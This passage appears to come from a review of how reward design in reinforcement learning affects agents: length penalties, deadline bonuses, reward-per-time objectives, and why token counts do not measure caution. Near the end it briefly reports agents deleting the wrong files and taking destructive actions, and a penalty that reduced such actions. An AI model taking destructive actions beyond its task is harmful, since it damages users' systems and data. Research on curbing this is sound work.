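In two other experiments, agents trained with length penalties also took fewer turns and succeeded less often. When Wan and colleagues trained web-search agents with a length penalty, the average number of turns fell from 5.41 to 4.66 and accuracy fell from 29.5% to 22.6%. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge computer code, a continuous penalty reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7 and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%.

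The code-judging system uses a more selective penalty. It applies only to unusually long attempts that score at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the attempts at the same task share the top score, so it does not affect failed attempts or rare successes on hard problems. In a comparison of two runs, this penalty shortened responses and avoided a late decline in reward that occurred without it.

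### Agents with a clock

Tokens and turns are poor measures of time when an agent uses tools. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, point out that a short response can call a slow tool, while a longer one can finish sooner if its tools respond quickly. They therefore trained agents with a limit on elapsed time. A late answer earns nothing. A correct answer on time earns a bonus that grows with the share of the permitted time used:

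sin(π/2 × time used / time limit).

An agent that answers correctly at half the limit gets 71% of the bonus, and one that answers just before the deadline gets nearly all of it. Within the deadline, the bonus has the opposite effect to a discount, because the agent gains by taking longer.

Ma and colleagues tested their model on AIME problems with three-quarters of the usual reasoning time. It finished 53% of them on time and got 33% right, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, finished 30% on time and got 27% right. The reward may explain only part of the difference, because the model also had extensive supervised training with timed examples.

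Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead maximise reward per unit of time, for agents whose actions include training other models. The algorithm estimates an achievable rate of reward, ρ, and subtracts ρ from an action's reward for every unit of time the action takes. For the three routes with immediate restarts, the best rate is 0.09 per step, so the fast route scores 0.90 − 0.09 × 10 = 0 and the slow route scores 0.99 − 0.09 × 50 = −3.51. As with the delivery robot, the objective rewards speed without a discount. Given the same amount of time, this method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 19.2% on a set of machine-learning competitions.

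A time limit can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, gave existing models different time limits. On aircraft design, Anthropic's Opus often stopped after about an hour when given a four-hour limit, sooner than it did with the full limit. No run reached its limit, so the runs differed only in the limit the model was told.

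Stopping early lowered scores. In a randomised comparison, one run with the full time limit beat the better of two runs with half the limit by 13 points on model training and by 7 to 8 on building and aircraft design. On the other two tasks the approaches tied. These tests used finished models, so they don't show which part of training led Opus to pace itself. They do show that a designer who removes every penalty for time can restore some of the pressure to finish quickly by stating a deadline.

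### Why token counts don't measure caution

Token counts can show whether a training method favours short responses. Combined with accuracy, they can also indicate whether the extra working helped on the test problems. They don't measure how careful a model will be when its actions have lasting effects.

A wrong answer in a maths test harms nobody, but an agent with access to a computer can delete the wrong files. It can do this after writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas an agent that stops to ask for permission may write only one line, so the length of a model's reasoning is weak evidence of care. A model's remarks about checking its work are also weak evidence. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reflected on its own work more often than the model it was trained from, but that this didn't necessarily make it more accurate.

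Counts of specific actions are more informative. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average number of different checks that coding agents ran after their last edit rose from 2.03 early in reinforcement learning to 2.53 late in it. On the same task at the same stage of training, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than attempts without them. This is a correlation, but it suggests that training for success can encourage checking when checks help the agent succeed.

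A designer can also penalise dangerous actions directly. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with such a penalty took one-sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained only on outcomes, and they issued more productive commands. The penalty applies to concrete actions that a program can verify. *RLVP* advises against penalising a lack of progress, so an agent isn't penalised for stopping to check its work.
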